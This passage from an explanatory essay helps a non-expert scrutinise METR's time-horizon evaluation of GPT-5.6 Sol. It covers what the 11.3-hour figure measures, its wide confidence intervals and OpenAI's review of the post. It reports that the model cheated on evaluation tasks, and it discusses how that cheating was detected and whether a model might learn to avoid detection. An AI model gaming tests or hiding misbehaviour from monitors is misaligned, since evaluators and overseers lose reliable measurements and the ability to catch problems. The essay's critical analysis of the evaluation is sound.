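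She might first ask what the number measures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is for a person, though people easily take 11 hours to mean that the model can work alone for that long. It adds that AI systems are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The tasks are also mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In January, one of the main researchers behind the original work wrote for METR (2026) that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. If that ratio still held, 11.3 hours of programming would correspond to about 7 to 17 minutes of such work.

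The next question is what the model is being compared with. METR compares it with skilled contractors who are also new to the project. An employee who knew the project would finish sooner, so the model would look worse beside that employee. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, and below Claude Mythos. Someone who saw only the 270-hour figure would think GPT-5.6 Sol was far ahead of both.

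The warning about small studies applies here. METR's suite contains about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours (METR, March 2026), so two of the three estimates are for tasks longer than any the model attempted. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate runs up to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, so the data hardly limit the answer.

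She should also ask about any omitted results. Leaving out the attempts with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Health researchers have a similar problem when people drop out of a trial, and the Ugandan primary-school study shows how much the missing data can matter. The nine concepts don't include asking about missing results or broken rules, so the secondary course might not have prompted her to ask the most important question in this case.

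Finally, she could ask who had a say in what METR published. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to review and approve the post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A reader has reason to wonder what a less favourable post would have looked like, though this arrangement doesn't make the numbers wrong.

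### Where the questions run out

A non-expert can understand METR's definition of cheating but can't check how METR applied it. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious attempts, which several people then review. Reviewing them well requires reading code and knowing what the task allowed. METR also thinks the wording of its instructions can affect how often a model cheats, and only someone who has run such tests could estimate by how much.

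A non-expert can work out part of the argument about scoring for herself. Counting cheating as success shows how often the model gets the desired score by any means, while counting it as failure shows how often the model succeeds within the rules. The second method may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating, and the scores alone don't show how many. An expert could check how close the model had come to a real solution before it cheated, or rerun the tasks with the loophole closed.

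Choosing the best curve also takes training in statistics and a close look at the data, though a reader without that training can still see that the choice matters. METR found that other reasonable curves lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 35%. If the same were true of GPT-5.6 Sol, its time horizon could fall from 11.3 hours to about 7.

She will find it even harder to decide how dangerous the model is. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The trend is less fragile than a single model's score. According to METR's January note, the trend matters more than any one model's time horizon, and horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, doubling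 roughly every three and a half months. But one model could still be far above the trend, and a non-expert cannot check the scores that OpenAI shared.

METR also found the cheating reassuring in one respect. The model misbehaved openly and OpenAI noticed, which suggested to METR that OpenAI would also notice something worse. A reader can test whether METR would have found any result reassuring by applying the rule from the eight-week study that a person's possible future estimates have to average out to her present one. If seeing open misbehaviour makes METR less worried, then seeing much less of it should make METR more worried. METR says it would, because a model that appeared to behave well might have learned to avoid detection. Its position is therefore consistent, but it could still be wrong. The attack on Hugging Face a few weeks later is a reason to reconsider how reassuring the open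 cheating was. The reader would need to know how OpenAI monitors its agents and what that monitoring missed to judge this.
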